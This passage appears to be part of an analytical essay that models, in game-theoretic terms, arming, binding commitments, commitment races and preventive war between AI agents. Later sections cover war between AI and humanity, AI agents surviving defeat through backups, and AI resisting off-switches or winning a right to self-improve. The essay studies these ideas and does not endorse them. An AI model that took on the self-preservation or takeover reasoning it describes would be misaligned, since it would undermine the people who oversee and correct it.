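Suppose that both programs hold g units of arms, split the goods equally and refuse to renegotiate, even if a stronger rival threatens them. Either owner can secretly add any amount of arms and attack before the other can respond. With R = 100 and m = 1, the best secret attack is worth φ(√200 − √g)², while keeping the agreement is worth 100 − g. Each program needs the smallest g at which attacking is worth no more than keeping the agreement.

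| Share of goods that survives a war (φ) | Arms each program needs | Goods each agent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 85 |
| 0.95 | 33 | 67 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |

With φ at 0.8, a commitment that does nothing to prevent secret arming still reduces arming from 50 to 15, because an attacker who arms secretly produces less and the war destroys some of the goods. But if a war would destroy almost nothing, as a quick takeover of a rival's computers might, the commitment reduces arming very little. Agents would then need commitments that covered every resource the other side owned.

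A rival also has to see a commitment before it can react to it. Kalai and colleagues describe an old disagreement among economists over whether people who act through agents can change the outcome of a game by giving those agents secret instructions. Katz and Shapiro argued in 1985 that they can't, and Fershtman and Kalai replied in 1993 that they can, under stronger assumptions about how the players reason. The disarmament program does need to be visible, because party 2 can't make its own disarmament depend on party 1's program unless it can read that program.

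### Will the commitment outlast the program?

Developers replace AI models often, and an agent might also design its own successor. A promise that binds only the current version is worth little, because the rival will expect the next version to arm. The agents would save the resources used for arms until the next release and then return to 50 each.

An agent that controls its own replacement could extend its promise to successors by refusing to give its resources to any that aren't bound in the same way. The proof-based programs suit this better than exact matching, since a new version can have completely different code as long as the rival can still prove that the new version will stay unarmed. Clifton mentions a more thorough solution, in which the agents build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, but this is effectively a merger and has the same problems.

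Most developers, however, don't ask the old model for permission before they train a new one. As with a merger, the company would have to be a party to the commitment, and the arrangement would again depend at least partly on courts or governments.

If nobody can change a program, nobody can repair it either, and an error in the part that checks the rival's code could set off an arms race that neither side wanted. An emergency override would let the developer fix such an error, but the rival could then no longer rely on the promise. The agents could instead allow changes only when both sides agree, which would let them fix mistakes without letting either one escape the promise alone. Each would still have to trust the other to approve honest repairs without demanding something in return.

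### Three obstacles on the way there

The three obstacles that Clifton sees to reading code also apply to binding commitments. One is strategic pressure early in the development of advanced AI, when an agent that takes time to make its commitments verifiable could fall behind.

In the baseline model, this pressure seems to depend more on how long the redesign leaves an agent defenceless than on the resources it uses. Suppose each agent has 100 units of resources and can invest 20 in a redesign that makes its commitments verifiable, but the commitments work only if both agents invest. If both do, neither needs arms, and each ends up with 80. If only one invests, they fall back on arming. They then have 180 units between them, so each puts 45 into arms and expects to end up with 45, including the one that didn't invest. If neither invests, each expects 50. An agent should therefore invest if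 it sees more than a one-in-eight chance that its rival will too. But this assumes that it can still arm if the rival doesn't invest. If the redesign left it defenceless for a week, a rival could take everything.

Another obstacle is that agents may learn to attack each other before they learn to make binding commitments. If so, they will go through a period in which the economists' model applies to them much as it does to states. By the time they can make commitments, they will already have used resources to build any arms from that period. Expecting a treaty could also lead them to arm more, for the same reason that agents might arm before a merger.

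Clifton's remaining obstacle is that there may be fundamental limits on computation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* notes that no general method can verify what an arbitrary program will do. This is less of an obstacle for an agent that wants others to trust it, because it can submit a simple program that is easy to check and let that program control its resources. Computation also takes time, but *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* proves a folk theorem for players whose payoffs shrink with the time their programs take. It is harder to check that the simple program really controls all of the agent's resources, because that depends more on the physical world than on code.

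### The case that enforcement will be easy

Some writers on AI cooperation divide every conflict into two problems. The parties have to choose one of the outcomes that neither could improve on without hurting the other, and they have to prevent cheating. These writers think that choosing is very hard, but that preventing cheating will be easy for advanced AI.

There are good reasons to think binding commitments can take the place of arms. Text matching, simulation and proof are very different mechanisms, and each can sustain disarmament in the example, so agents don't depend on any one of them working. As Clifton points out, AI agents can also let a rival inspect a copy of them for as long as it likes, which no government can do. Enforcement doesn't have to be perfect either. In the example with secret arming, agents that couldn't police each other's hidden resources at all still avoided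 70 per cent of the baseline arming, as long as war was fairly destructive.

The argument is weakest for the period in which it would matter most, because it is about agents that understand their own code, control their own resources and can decide what their successors will be like. Current systems can't do any of these things well enough, and their developers have good reasons not to give them the last two abilities. Until that changes, the promises that count will be the developers' own, which are as hard to enforce as any other promises between companies or states.

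Even if enforcement becomes easy, the agents will still have to agree on a division between 17 and 183. Each could then bind itself to insist on the larger share.

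## Can the power to commit make conflict more likely?

An agent that can bind itself to disarm can also do so to a demand. Suppose agents A and B must divide goods worth 100, and a war would destroy half of the goods and leave each agent with 25 on average. If A visibly binds itself to accept no less than 60, B will take the remaining 40, because fighting would get it only 25 on average. A could have demanded 74, since 26 is still better for B than a war.

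Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained why limiting your own options can help you in bargaining. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling noted that the seller could pay the third party to cancel the bet. Similarly, a rival could try to pay an AI agent's developer to remove the agent's commitment, if the developer can still rewrite the agent.

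### When both sides commit

Schelling imagined a culture in which an oath makes any offer final, so whoever speaks first wins. But if the two sides bargain by letter, and an oath binds its writer as soon as he signs, both may sign before either letter arrives. They are then stuck with demands that can't both be met.

AI agents could have the same problem even if they can read each other's code, because reading takes time. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource before either has verified what the other did.

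Suppose each agent in the example commits to demanding either 60 or 40 without seeing the other's choice. If both demand 40, they share the remaining 20 units.

| | B demands 60 | B demands 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 60 | War: 25 each | A gets 60, B gets 40 |
| A demands 40 | A gets 40, B gets 60 | 50 each |

This is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. It has two equilibria without randomising. In each, one agent gets 60 and the other gets 40, but identical agents have no obvious way to choose who gets the 60. In the only equilibrium where both use the same strategy, they randomise. If B demands 60 with probability x, A expects 60 − 35x from demanding 60 and 50 − 10x from demanding 40. These are equal when x = 0.4, so each agent demands 60 with probability 0.4, and 16 per cent of encounters end in war. Each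 agent expects 46, compared with 50 from an even split.

If a war would leave nothing, x falls to 0.2 and only 4 per cent of encounters end in war. If it would leave each side with 40, demanding 60 never does worse than demanding 40, so x rises to 1 and the agents always fight. Average losses also rise from 4 units to 8 and then to 20 as war becomes less destructive. The payoffs are invented, so the percentages only illustrate the mechanism and don't estimate how often real agents would fight.

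These wars don't require private information or an inability to commit. Clifton attributes them to a separate cause, miscoordination, and points out that Fearon ruled it out by assuming that the parties settle on an efficient outcome whenever one exists. A fair lottery between the two stable outcomes would give each agent 50 on average with no risk of war, but the agents would have to agree to it before binding themselves to demands.

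### Commitments that sometimes fail

Economists later asked what happens if commitments are less reliable than Schelling's oath. In a model Vincent Crawford published in 1982, both sides make demands at the same time. If the demands clash, each side can back down, but doing so carries a penalty whose size it learns only after making its demand. The two sides can fail to reach a deal because both find the penalty too large.

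Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen found in 2008 that commitment can cause more conflict when attempts to commit usually succeed than when they always do. Suppose each side can pay a tiny cost to try to bind itself to demanding 75 out of 100, and each attempt succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If B's attempt succeeds, A gets 25 whether it gives in or fights, so A loses only the tiny cost by trying too. If B's attempt fails, A can win 75 instead of 50. Both sides therefore always try, and in 81 per cent of encounters both succeed and go to war. If attempts never failed, A would gain nothing by committing against a B that was sure to commit, so even a tiny cost would deter it. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* explains that the clash may be unavoidable if the parties can try to commit only before negotiations begin.

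Commitments that wear off are less dangerous because they delay agreement instead of causing permanent deadlock. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), commitments decay at random. Both sides begin with incompatible demands and reach agreement once one side's commitment decays. The faster commitments decay, the more equal the terms. If an agent commits through a program that nobody can change, its commitment can't decay, and the deadlock could be permanent.

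Having more parties can make the problem worse. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that when agreement must be unanimous, a wasteful equilibrium always exists, and efficient ones exist only if commitments are likely enough to bind and the parties are few enough. Every equilibrium is efficient under majority rule. But armed agents with no government above them are closer to the unanimous case, because an agent that loses a vote can still fight.

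### More credible threats

Clifton warns that a better ability to commit could increase losses from threats, even if perfect commitment would eliminate them. He bases this partly on unpublished modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems. However, a simple example can show how it could happen.

Suppose A threatens to attack unless its target hands over 20 units. A would lose 10 by attacking. Half of all targets would lose 60 in an attack and the rest would lose 25, and A can't tell which kind it is facing. Let q be the chance that A's threat is binding. If it isn't, A backs down when the target refuses, and loses nothing. A target that refuses therefore expects to lose 60q if it is vulnerable and 25q if it is tougher. The vulnerable target gives in if 60q is more than 20, which means q is above 1/3. The tougher one gives in if 25q is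 more than 20, which means q is above 0.8.

| Chance that the threat binds (q) | Does A make the threat? | Who pays | Encounters that end in an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | No | Nobody | 0% |
| 0.5 | Yes | Vulnerable targets | 25% |
| 0.7 | Yes | Vulnerable targets | 35% |
| 0.9 | Yes | Everyone | 0% |

Attacks therefore become more common as credibility improves, until credibility is high enough that every target gives in. The last row is peaceful, but A extorts 20 units from everyone it meets.

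### Racing to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, applied Schelling's reasoning to AI systems that can rewrite themselves. An agent that judges actions only by their consequences will give in to a credible threat, and will make threats when it expects others to give in. Two such agents each want to commit first. Being first depends on the order in which the agents learn about each other, because a commitment can't influence an agent that doesn't know about it. Schelling had noticed that a negotiator who can't receive messages has an advantage for this reason. An AI agent might therefore refuse to read its rival's code until it has made its own commitment.

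The race also pushes agents to commit before they have thought carefully. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that bind themselves to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One measures fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, war would destroy everything, and B has no use for more than 60. The Nash solution gives each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 62.5 and B 37.5, because it divides the units in proportion to the most each side could gain, which is 100 for A and 60 for B. If A has bound itself to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, they demand 112.5 units in total. Each treats the other as the bully, and they go to war.

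In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to go first could make even advanced agents commit before they have enough experience to foresee this danger. He also suggests that threats and damaging fights, though fairly rare among people, could be more common among AI agents, which could bind themselves simply by changing their code, might be harder to retaliate against, and might care less about their reputation. He is not certain that commitment races are a big problem.

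No one has shown that there is an easy solution, either. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* suggested that an agent could resist pressure by not simulating its rival until it had committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

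The argument is strongest for agents that can already make irreversible commitments but can't yet quickly verify each other's commitments. It is weaker for today's AI agents, because their developers can change them. A developer could still enter a race to commit itself, for instance by giving its agent bargaining instructions that the developer can't easily withdraw.

### Committing to arms instead of demands

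A commitment to a demand pays because the other side's best response is to give way. A commitment to a fixed amount of arms doesn't have this effect between equal rivals. In the baseline model with m = 1, suppose party 1 commits to G₁ and party 2 then chooses its best reply. Party 2 arms until

G₁ + G₂ = √(2R × G₁)

Putting this into party 1's expected goods gives

V₁ = √(2R × G₁) − G₁

With R = 100, party 1 expects 47 units if it commits to 30 units of arms, 50 if it commits to 50, and 48 if it commits to 70, so it can't improve on the baseline by going first.

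The economist Avinash Dixit showed in 1987 that unequal rivals can gain by committing first in a contest for a fixed prize. Suppose the prize is 100, each side pays for its own arms, and one unit of the stronger side's arms counts as much as 1.5 units of the weaker side's. The table gives each side's arms and its expected gain after paying for them.

| Who commits first | Stronger side's arms | Weaker side's arms | Stronger side expects | Weaker side expects |
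|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 24 | 24 | 36 | 16 |
| Stronger side | 37.5 | 19 | 37.5 | 6 |
| Weaker side | 22 | 17 | 44 | 17 |

If the stronger side goes first, it arms heavily to discourage its rival, and total arming rises from 48 to about 56. If the weaker side goes first, it arms lightly, the stronger side responds by arming less, and the total falls to about 39. Both sides prefer the weaker one to go first, so they have no reason to race to go first. In the baseline model, where arming reduces what the sides are fighting over, neither side gains by going first, even if one side's arms are more effective.

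Commitments to demands can still affect arming, because arms determine what each side could expect from a war. Suppose that in the baseline model the surviving share is φ = 0.5, and both parties know that party 1 will be the first to commit to a demand. Party 1 will leave party 2 only what it could get by fighting. Party 2 therefore arms with 44 units to protect its share, while party 1 needs only 22. Total arming is the same as if they had split the gain from peace equally, but party 1 ends up with 89 units of goods and party 2 with 44.

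If each party is equally likely to commit first and they never clash, each arms with 33. If 16 per cent of encounters end in a clash regardless of arming, each arms with 35, because arms matter more in a war than in a settlement. These figures come from an extension of the baseline model, not from published work. A commitment race therefore seems mainly to increase fighting, with a smaller effect on arming.

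### Commitments with a second chance

An agent could avoid a clash by committing to demand 60 but accept 40 if its rival has also committed to demanding 60. But DiGiovanni points out that a rival could exploit this by making a high demand. If B knows that A will back down, B can commit to demanding 60 and get it. Each agent may therefore prefer a commitment with no exceptions.

Clifton suggests layers of conditional commitments, in which agents whose first demands clash go on to a second round of bargaining, then a third if necessary. If each round failed 16 per cent of the time, two rounds would reduce the risk of war to less than 3 per cent, but the prospect of a second round changes how the agents behave in the first. If the second round simply repeats the first, it is worth 46 to each agent. Each then does better by demanding 60 in the first round, whatever the other does, so the first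 round always fails and the risk of war is still 16 per cent.

If agents lose something by going to a second round, they have a reason to make modest demands in the first. When each agent loses 16 units by reaching the second round, a quarter of encounters get that far and only 4 per cent end in war. But each agent's expected payoff is 45 units, slightly less than with no second round, because the losses from delay outweigh the gains from fewer wars.

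### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents may be unable to agree even to split the goods equally. If each agent expects the other to give way, each expects to get 60 and will reject 50. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of someone who can either let Alice and Bob play Chicken or give them $5 each. Which option is better for them depends on how they would play.

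A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. The agents keep their original demands but agree to make a clash less harmful, for example by holding a lottery with the same odds as the war they would have fought. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the idea began with unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. He and Vincent Conitzer published a more general version in 2022.

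Surrogate goals do something similar for threats. A developer gives its agent an additional goal that matters to nobody else, such as preventing a rival from simulating clouds. The agent must be as likely to give in to threats against this goal as to threats against what its developer really values. If it ignored threats about clouds, the rival would threaten something important instead. If a threat to simulate clouds is also slightly easier to carry out, the rival has reason to choose it, and nobody suffers much if the rival carries it out.

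In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) designed programs that renegotiate. Each program computes what would happen if both sides followed their original programs. If that outcome is wasteful and both sides propose the same improvement, the two sides carry it out. Otherwise they follow their original programs. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each agent is willing to renegotiate at least far enough to guarantee itself the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. In the example, that payoff is 40, compared with 25 from a war.

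A fallback of 40 helps only if the agents don't respond by demanding more. If each still demands 60 with probability 0.4, each agent's expected payoff rises from 46 to 48.4. But with this fallback, demanding 60 is never worse than demanding 40. If both therefore always demand 60, each gets 40, which is less than the 46 it could expect without the fallback.

DiGiovanni considers two conditions that might prevent this. The weaker one requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not its rival takes part in the scheme. The stricter one requires the agent to demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that its rival wouldn't take part. An agent that always demands 60, but would have demanded only 50 without the prospect of a fallback, meets the weaker condition and fails the stricter one. Researchers haven't settled which condition is necessary.

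The proof also assumes that the agents choose their programs independently and that each can see exactly how the other's program would have responded to different programs. Nobody can see this in today's neural networks. Each agent must also believe that its rival won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. Agents could still insist on different improvements, which would recreate the original problem, although the guaranteed minimum partly solves this.

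Another approach replaces the dangerous game with a harmless copy. The agents commit to act on the copy's result, then announce their moves in it. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) assumes that agents play two games in corresponding ways if the games have the same structure, so nobody has to predict what they will do. In the example, a copy can't help by itself, because three of the four outcomes already use all 100 units and improving only the fourth would change the structure.

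Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how an outside investor could help. Suppose the agents promise never to fight. If both demand 60, each keeps 29 and the investor takes 42. After any other result, the investor pays each agent 4. Each agent's payoff is always 4 units higher than in the original game, so the agents have the same reasons to demand 60 as before. The investor gains 42 in 16 per cent of encounters and pays 8 in the rest, so it breaks even on average, and each agent's expected payoff is 50.

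Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that arrangements of this kind exist for almost any game in which the players' interests aren't completely opposed. But the investor has to predict how often the agents will clash, and the agents could cheat it by secretly agreeing not to clash.

### Waiting to commit

Agents could also wait until they know more. Whether this is better than committing immediately depends on how quickly they can check each other's commitments. Suppose A thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that B has already bound itself to 60, and that B will give way if it sees A's commitment first. If A commits to 60 without checking, it expects 53. If A spends an hour checking, and an uncommitted B has an even chance of committing during that hour, A expects only 48. But if a faster check cut the chance of B committing in the meantime to 10 per cent, A would expect about 54, so waiting would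 be better.

Clifton suggests giving human overseers a manual on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage in their AI. This could prevent some hasty commitments, but a developer that expects its rivals to commit early would still be tempted to ignore it.

A rule against all early commitments could also backfire. Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments, since an agent that sets its demands after adopting a surrogate goal still has something to lose if a rival carries out its threat. DiGiovanni also warns that a developer might forbid its AI to change its goals without human approval. That precaution is sensible, but it would stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal if no human was available to approve it.

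## Do fast growth and long horizons favour fighting over settling?

Two agents that know each other's strength and avoid rash commitments can still go to war, because the winner may never have to arm again. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, argued that this prospect can outweigh what the war destroys. Their argument requires that the rivals can't make an enforceable contract on future arms, and that a war changes their future strength in a way that a settlement does not.

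### A war that ends the need to arm

In the two-period model that Garfinkel and Skaperdas use to explain this, two parties contest a fixed amount of goods in each period, say 200 units, or R = 100 per party. Each party pays for its own arms, and then they either fight or settle by splitting the gain from peace equally. If they fight in the first period, the loser disappears. The winner takes whatever survives in both periods and doesn't need to arm in the second.

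If the parties settle in the first period, they have to arm again in the second. One more unit of arms then raises a party's share by φ × m/(4G) and costs one unit, so each party stops arming where

φ × (m / 4G) × 2R = 1

which gives G = φmR/2. Each party gets half of the goods and pays for its arms, so the second period is worth R − φmR/2.

By the time the parties choose between war and settlement in the first period, they have already paid for their first-period arms. Settling gives each party R now and R − φmR/2 later. Fighting gives it an even chance of 2φR in both periods. With λ as the weight on the future, the parties fight if

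φR(1 + λ) > R + λ(R − φmR/2)

or, after rearranging,

φ > (1 + λ) / (1 + λ + λm/2)

With m = 1 and λ = 1, the right-hand side is 0.8, so the parties fight if a war would destroy less than 20 per cent of the goods. The table shows what each party expects to get over both periods, before subtracting its first-period arms.

| Share of goods that survives a war (φ) | Second-period arms if they settle | Settling is worth | Fighting is worth |
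|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35 | 165 | 140 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 160 | 160 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 155 | 180 |
| 1 | 50 | 150 | 200 |

When φ is 0.9, each party loses 10 units of goods per period by going to war but saves 45 units of arms. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes the same trade-off between the long-term cost of deterring a threat and the expected cost of trying to eliminate it. Powell notes that many models of war omit this trade-off because they leave out the cost of arms. The parties would still fight if they could read each other's code, because neither has misjudged anything.

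War also affects the timing of arming. Because the winner gets the goods of both periods, the first-period contest is worth twice as much, and each party spends 90 units on it instead of 45. If the parties settled, and the settlement reflected what each could win over both periods, each would still spend 90 in the first period and then another 45 in the second. In this example, parties that fight therefore spend less on arms in total (90 each) than parties that settle (135 each).

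### Why patience can lead to war

The more patient the parties are, the more destruction they accept before they prefer to settle. With m = 1, they accept a war that destroys up to 9 per cent of the goods if λ is 0.25, 14 per cent if it is 0.5 and 20 per cent if it is 1. This is because part of the gain from winning is having no rival next year, which is worth nothing to a party that doesn't care about the future. The parties also accept more destruction when conflict is more decisive, because they would then arm more if they settled, and victory saves them that arming.

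Patience is usually thought to support cooperation. Parties that meet repeatedly can punish each other later for cheating today, and this threat matters more to a party that values the future. The two-period model cannot include such punishments because it ends after the second period. In the example with φ = 0.9, war is worthwhile only if each party would otherwise spend more than 20 units on arms in the second period, so patient rivals that could hold each other to 15 units would have no reason to fight.

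But a party that has been destroyed can't punish anyone. In *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2009) argue that the results on repeated cooperation suit settings where a conflict leaves the rivals' relative strength unchanged. They also show that the case for war doesn't depend on a known last period. In their model, two sides contest a prize every period with no fixed end, and a war destroys part of the prize only in the period when they fight.

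Suppose the prize is 100, each side spends 10 on arms every period, and a war would destroy 50 but end the arms spending. The war saves 20 in every later period, so the two sides together gain from it if they expect more than two and a half later periods, which means the chance of continuing after each period must be above about 71 per cent. No payment from one side to the other can then prevent the war, because settling would leave them with less in total.

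McBride and Skaperdas tested the prediction in a laboratory. Subjects chose between a certain payoff from settling and a gamble on conflict, and after each round the game continued with a fixed probability. They chose conflict more often when the game was likely to continue, especially compared with games sure to end after one round. The experimenters set the cost of arms themselves, so the experiment tested only the decision to fight, not the decision to arm.

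AI agents could be much more or much less patient than people. Software doesn't age, and an agent with goals about the distant future might value the next decade as highly as today. But an agent that cares only about finishing its current task has a λ close to zero, so it has no reason to fight for an advantage it would enjoy later. Developers who train agents to pursue goals over longer periods could raise λ without intending to.

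### When the loser has a backup

The loser in the two-period model disappears, but an AI agent that loses a war might restart from a backup. Suppose this happens with probability s, and the loser returns in the second period as the winner's equal. The two then have to arm again, and they reach a settlement over the goods that survived the war. This extension is not in the published work.

With φ = 0.9 and m = λ = 1, a war leaves 180 units of goods for the second period. If the loser returns, each side spends 40.5 units on arms. Fighting is therefore worth 180 − 40.5s to each party, while settling is still worth 155. Once the chance of survival passes about 0.62, settling is better. For other values, the parties fight only if

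λφ(m/2)(1 − sφ) > (1 − φ)(1 + λ)

The left-hand side is the arming that a war saves and the right-hand side is what it destroys, both as a fraction of R. If survival is certain, the war in the example destroys 20 units per party and saves only 4.5 units of arming, because there are slightly fewer goods left to arm over. For any m up to 1, the highest value that Garfinkel and Skaperdas consider here, such a war never saves more than it destroys.

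Backups have to be more reliable when attacks are more precise. If a war would destroy only 1 per cent of the goods, backups have to give about a 97 per cent chance of survival to prevent it. A backup on only one side may not be enough. Suppose φ is 0.9, the two sides are equally armed, and only one is certain to survive. Fighting is then worth about 320 to the two sides together and settling is worth 310, so no division is better than war for both.

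Backups do more to prevent fighting than to reduce arming. If both sides are certain to survive, the first war is no longer worth twice as much, so each side spends 45 on arms in each period. That totals 90 each, the same as they would have spent if they had fought without backups.

The weakest assumption is that the loser returns as an equal. A backup restores an agent's code but not the chips the winner has taken, and a weaker rival is easier to guard against. McBride and Skaperdas report that patience still favours war if a party has to lose a series of small conflicts before it drops out, so a backup that only delays defeat might not keep the peace. But a winner that fears hidden copies might keep arming against a rival that no longer exists, which would make the victory less valuable. Finally, a backup counts as survival only if the agent cares about what its copy will achieve.

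Some of the logic of repeated games also applies again in the extension. A loser that is sure to return can punish the winner, so patience could help the two sides limit their arms.

### When the goods grow

The two-period model keeps the amount of goods fixed, but AI agents could make an economy grow quickly. Suppose the goods increase fivefold between the two periods, and a war destroys the same share of them in each period. The second period then matters five times as much, so 5λ replaces λ in the condition for war. With m = λ = 1, the parties fight if a war would destroy less than 29 per cent of the goods, compared with 20 per cent without growth. This threshold stays below a third however fast the goods grow.

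Growth therefore makes war more attractive in this model even when it leaves the balance of power unchanged. The effect could reverse if the war stopped the growth, for example by destroying chip factories.

One agent could also grow faster than another, but because of the paradox of power, extra resources don't improve its odds straight away. With m = 1, the odds stay even until the richer party has three times its rival's resources, when the poorer one is putting everything it has into arms. At nine times, the richer party's chance of winning rises to about 68 per cent. Better weapons would shift the odds sooner than extra resources would.

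Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts between states exceedingly rare. An AI agent with access to spare chips could start thousands of copies in a day, whereas a country needs decades to raise and train that many extra workers. But an agent without spare chips can only divide the same computing power among more copies, so its growth depends on how fast it can buy, build or steal hardware.

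### Striking before the rival grows

A party that expects its rival to overtake it has another reason to fight. In one of Powell's examples, two states divide an endless flow of goods, and one state's chance of winning a war is about to rise. Suppose the flow is 100 units per period, a war would permanently cut it to 80, and the rising state's chance of winning will go from 30 to 70 per cent in a single period.

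If the declining side fights now, it has a 70 per cent chance of winning and can expect 56 units per period. If it waits, the rising side will soon be able to expect 56 from a war, so the declining side will get only 44. The rising side can offer all 100 units today, but it can't commit to giving more than 44 later. Compared with fighting, waiting gives the declining side 44 more units today and 12 fewer in every later period. It attacks if it values each period more than about 79 per cent as much as the one before. As in the two-period model, patience makes war more likely.

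Powell's general result is that bargaining must fail if the shift in power within one period is larger than the surplus from peace, which is what remains after each side gets what it could win by fighting. In this example, if both sides are very patient, they fight when

Δφ > 1 − φ

where Δ is the rise in the stronger-growing side's chance of winning. With φ = 0.8, a shift of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. If the chance rose only from 30 to 50 per cent, the declining side could keep 60 units per period, which is better than the 56 it expects from fighting.

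The speed of the shift matters because the rising side can offer compensation only while it is still weak. Suppose the declining side values each period 90 per cent as much as the one before, and fighting now is worth 560 to it. If its rival's share of power rises from 30 to 70 per cent in one period, waiting is worth at most 496, so the declining side attacks. If the same rise takes three periods and the rising side hands over all the goods in the meantime, waiting is worth about 592. Slower growth can therefore prevent a war even if the final balance of power is the same.

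A first-strike advantage can have the same effect as growth. Powell shows that a side that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first and so gain power suddenly. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) likewise treat a first-strike advantage as a large, rapid power shift. Suppose two equal agents are dividing 100 units, each would win 65 per cent of the time by attacking first, and φ is 0.8. Each could expect 52 units from a surprise attack. No peaceful split gives both at least 52, so neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Knowing of secret flaws in a rival's software could give an agent this kind of advantage.

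In Powell's model of shifting power, states don't choose between arms and production, so the model predicts when they fight but not how much they arm. A preventive war works only if it stops the rival's growth. An attack on an agent that can restart elsewhere might only delay the shift in power and leave a hostile rival behind.

### AI and humanity as the two sides

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this reasoning to a conflict between humanity and AI systems with conflicting goals and roughly human-level power. The AI side could be a single agent, a swarm of copies or an AI government. He argues that humanity can't count on AI to keep today's bargain, because AI will probably become much stronger.

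He gives three reasons to expect a power shift. Models improve predictably when developers use more data and computing power. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. AI systems could also speed up AI research, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner. He considers sudden jumps especially dangerous, and compares them to the Iraqi nuclear programme, which led Israel to bomb a reactor in 1981. If the AI side expects humanity to attack, it also has a reason to attack first.

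The step from capabilities to power is the least certain part of this argument. Powell's model requires a jump in the chance of winning a war, and an AI can get much better at mathematics without changing that chance by 25 percentage points. Goldstein himself points out that nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. He uses this point to explain a different cause of war, disagreement between the two sides about who would win, but the same uncertainty makes the size of any power shift hard to predict.

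Humanity also differs from most declining powers because it builds its rival. People can decide how many chips to make and which models to train, a kind of control Sparta didn't have over Athens's growth. Goldstein therefore suggests limiting the growth of AI capabilities and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. If this turned one large jump into several small ones, the two sides would have more time to renegotiate. Such a limit would be hard to keep, though, because competitors could overtake a developer that slowed down.

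Some bargains would themselves change the balance of power, for example by weakening an AI that accepted an off-switch or strengthening one that won the right to improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited right to it allows a limited power shift.

This may be too pessimistic. Powell discusses a result of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. If each small concession changes the chance of winning a war only slightly, the states never fight, and one gradually cedes territory to the other. In Powell's version, war requires that chance to jump by at least (1 − φ)/φ, or 25 percentage points when φ is 0.8. So the two sides could perhaps agree on a slowly rising limit on computing power. An off-switch is harder to concede gradually because it either works or it doesn't.

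Goldstein also argues that a war between AI and humanity would be hard to limit. Human enemies often observe limits without agreeing on them, such as not crossing a river or not using poison gas. These limits tend to work when each side can spare the other something similar. AI systems might have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return, and their data centres might be inside human cities.

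An unlimited war would be far worse than a limited one, but the prospect of such destruction could also make it less likely. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, both sides settle if they expect a war to destroy more than a fifth of the goods. The greater danger in that model is a war that both sides expect to be short and to destroy little, particularly if they are wrong.

### States that build AI

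The declining side could also be a state whose rival is about to build powerful AI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider this case, with the United States as the rising side. Other governments might fear that AI would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way in every dispute indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt such an advantage is possible, but point out that fear of it could be enough to cause a preventive war. They note that researchers disagree dramatically about how likely this is.

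They ask how the United States could show that it would not use such power to threaten other countries' survival. A sacrifice made today doesn't prove much, because an aggressive state would make it too. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 20 to any rising state, and an aggressive one would gain another 50 by dominating its rivals later. A peaceful state would sacrifice up to 20 to reassure its rivals, but an aggressive state would sacrifice up to 70. A penalty for breaking a promise not to threaten them works better, but it would have to exceed 50 even after AI had made the state much richer. Future leaders might also want to use a power that today's leaders would not.

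The United States could create such a penalty by keeping many of its AI chips abroad. It could use them remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. The United States might be strong enough by then to take the chips back, although it would have to do so while also attacking its rival. Rival AI agents could try something similar by running on hardware that the other side can switch off, but an agent with backups elsewhere would have less to lose.

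Another option is to build AI systems that refuse to help with an attack. No one can yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and rivals would also have to check that there was no secret system without this restriction. A system that did refuse might still help build a successor that wouldn't.

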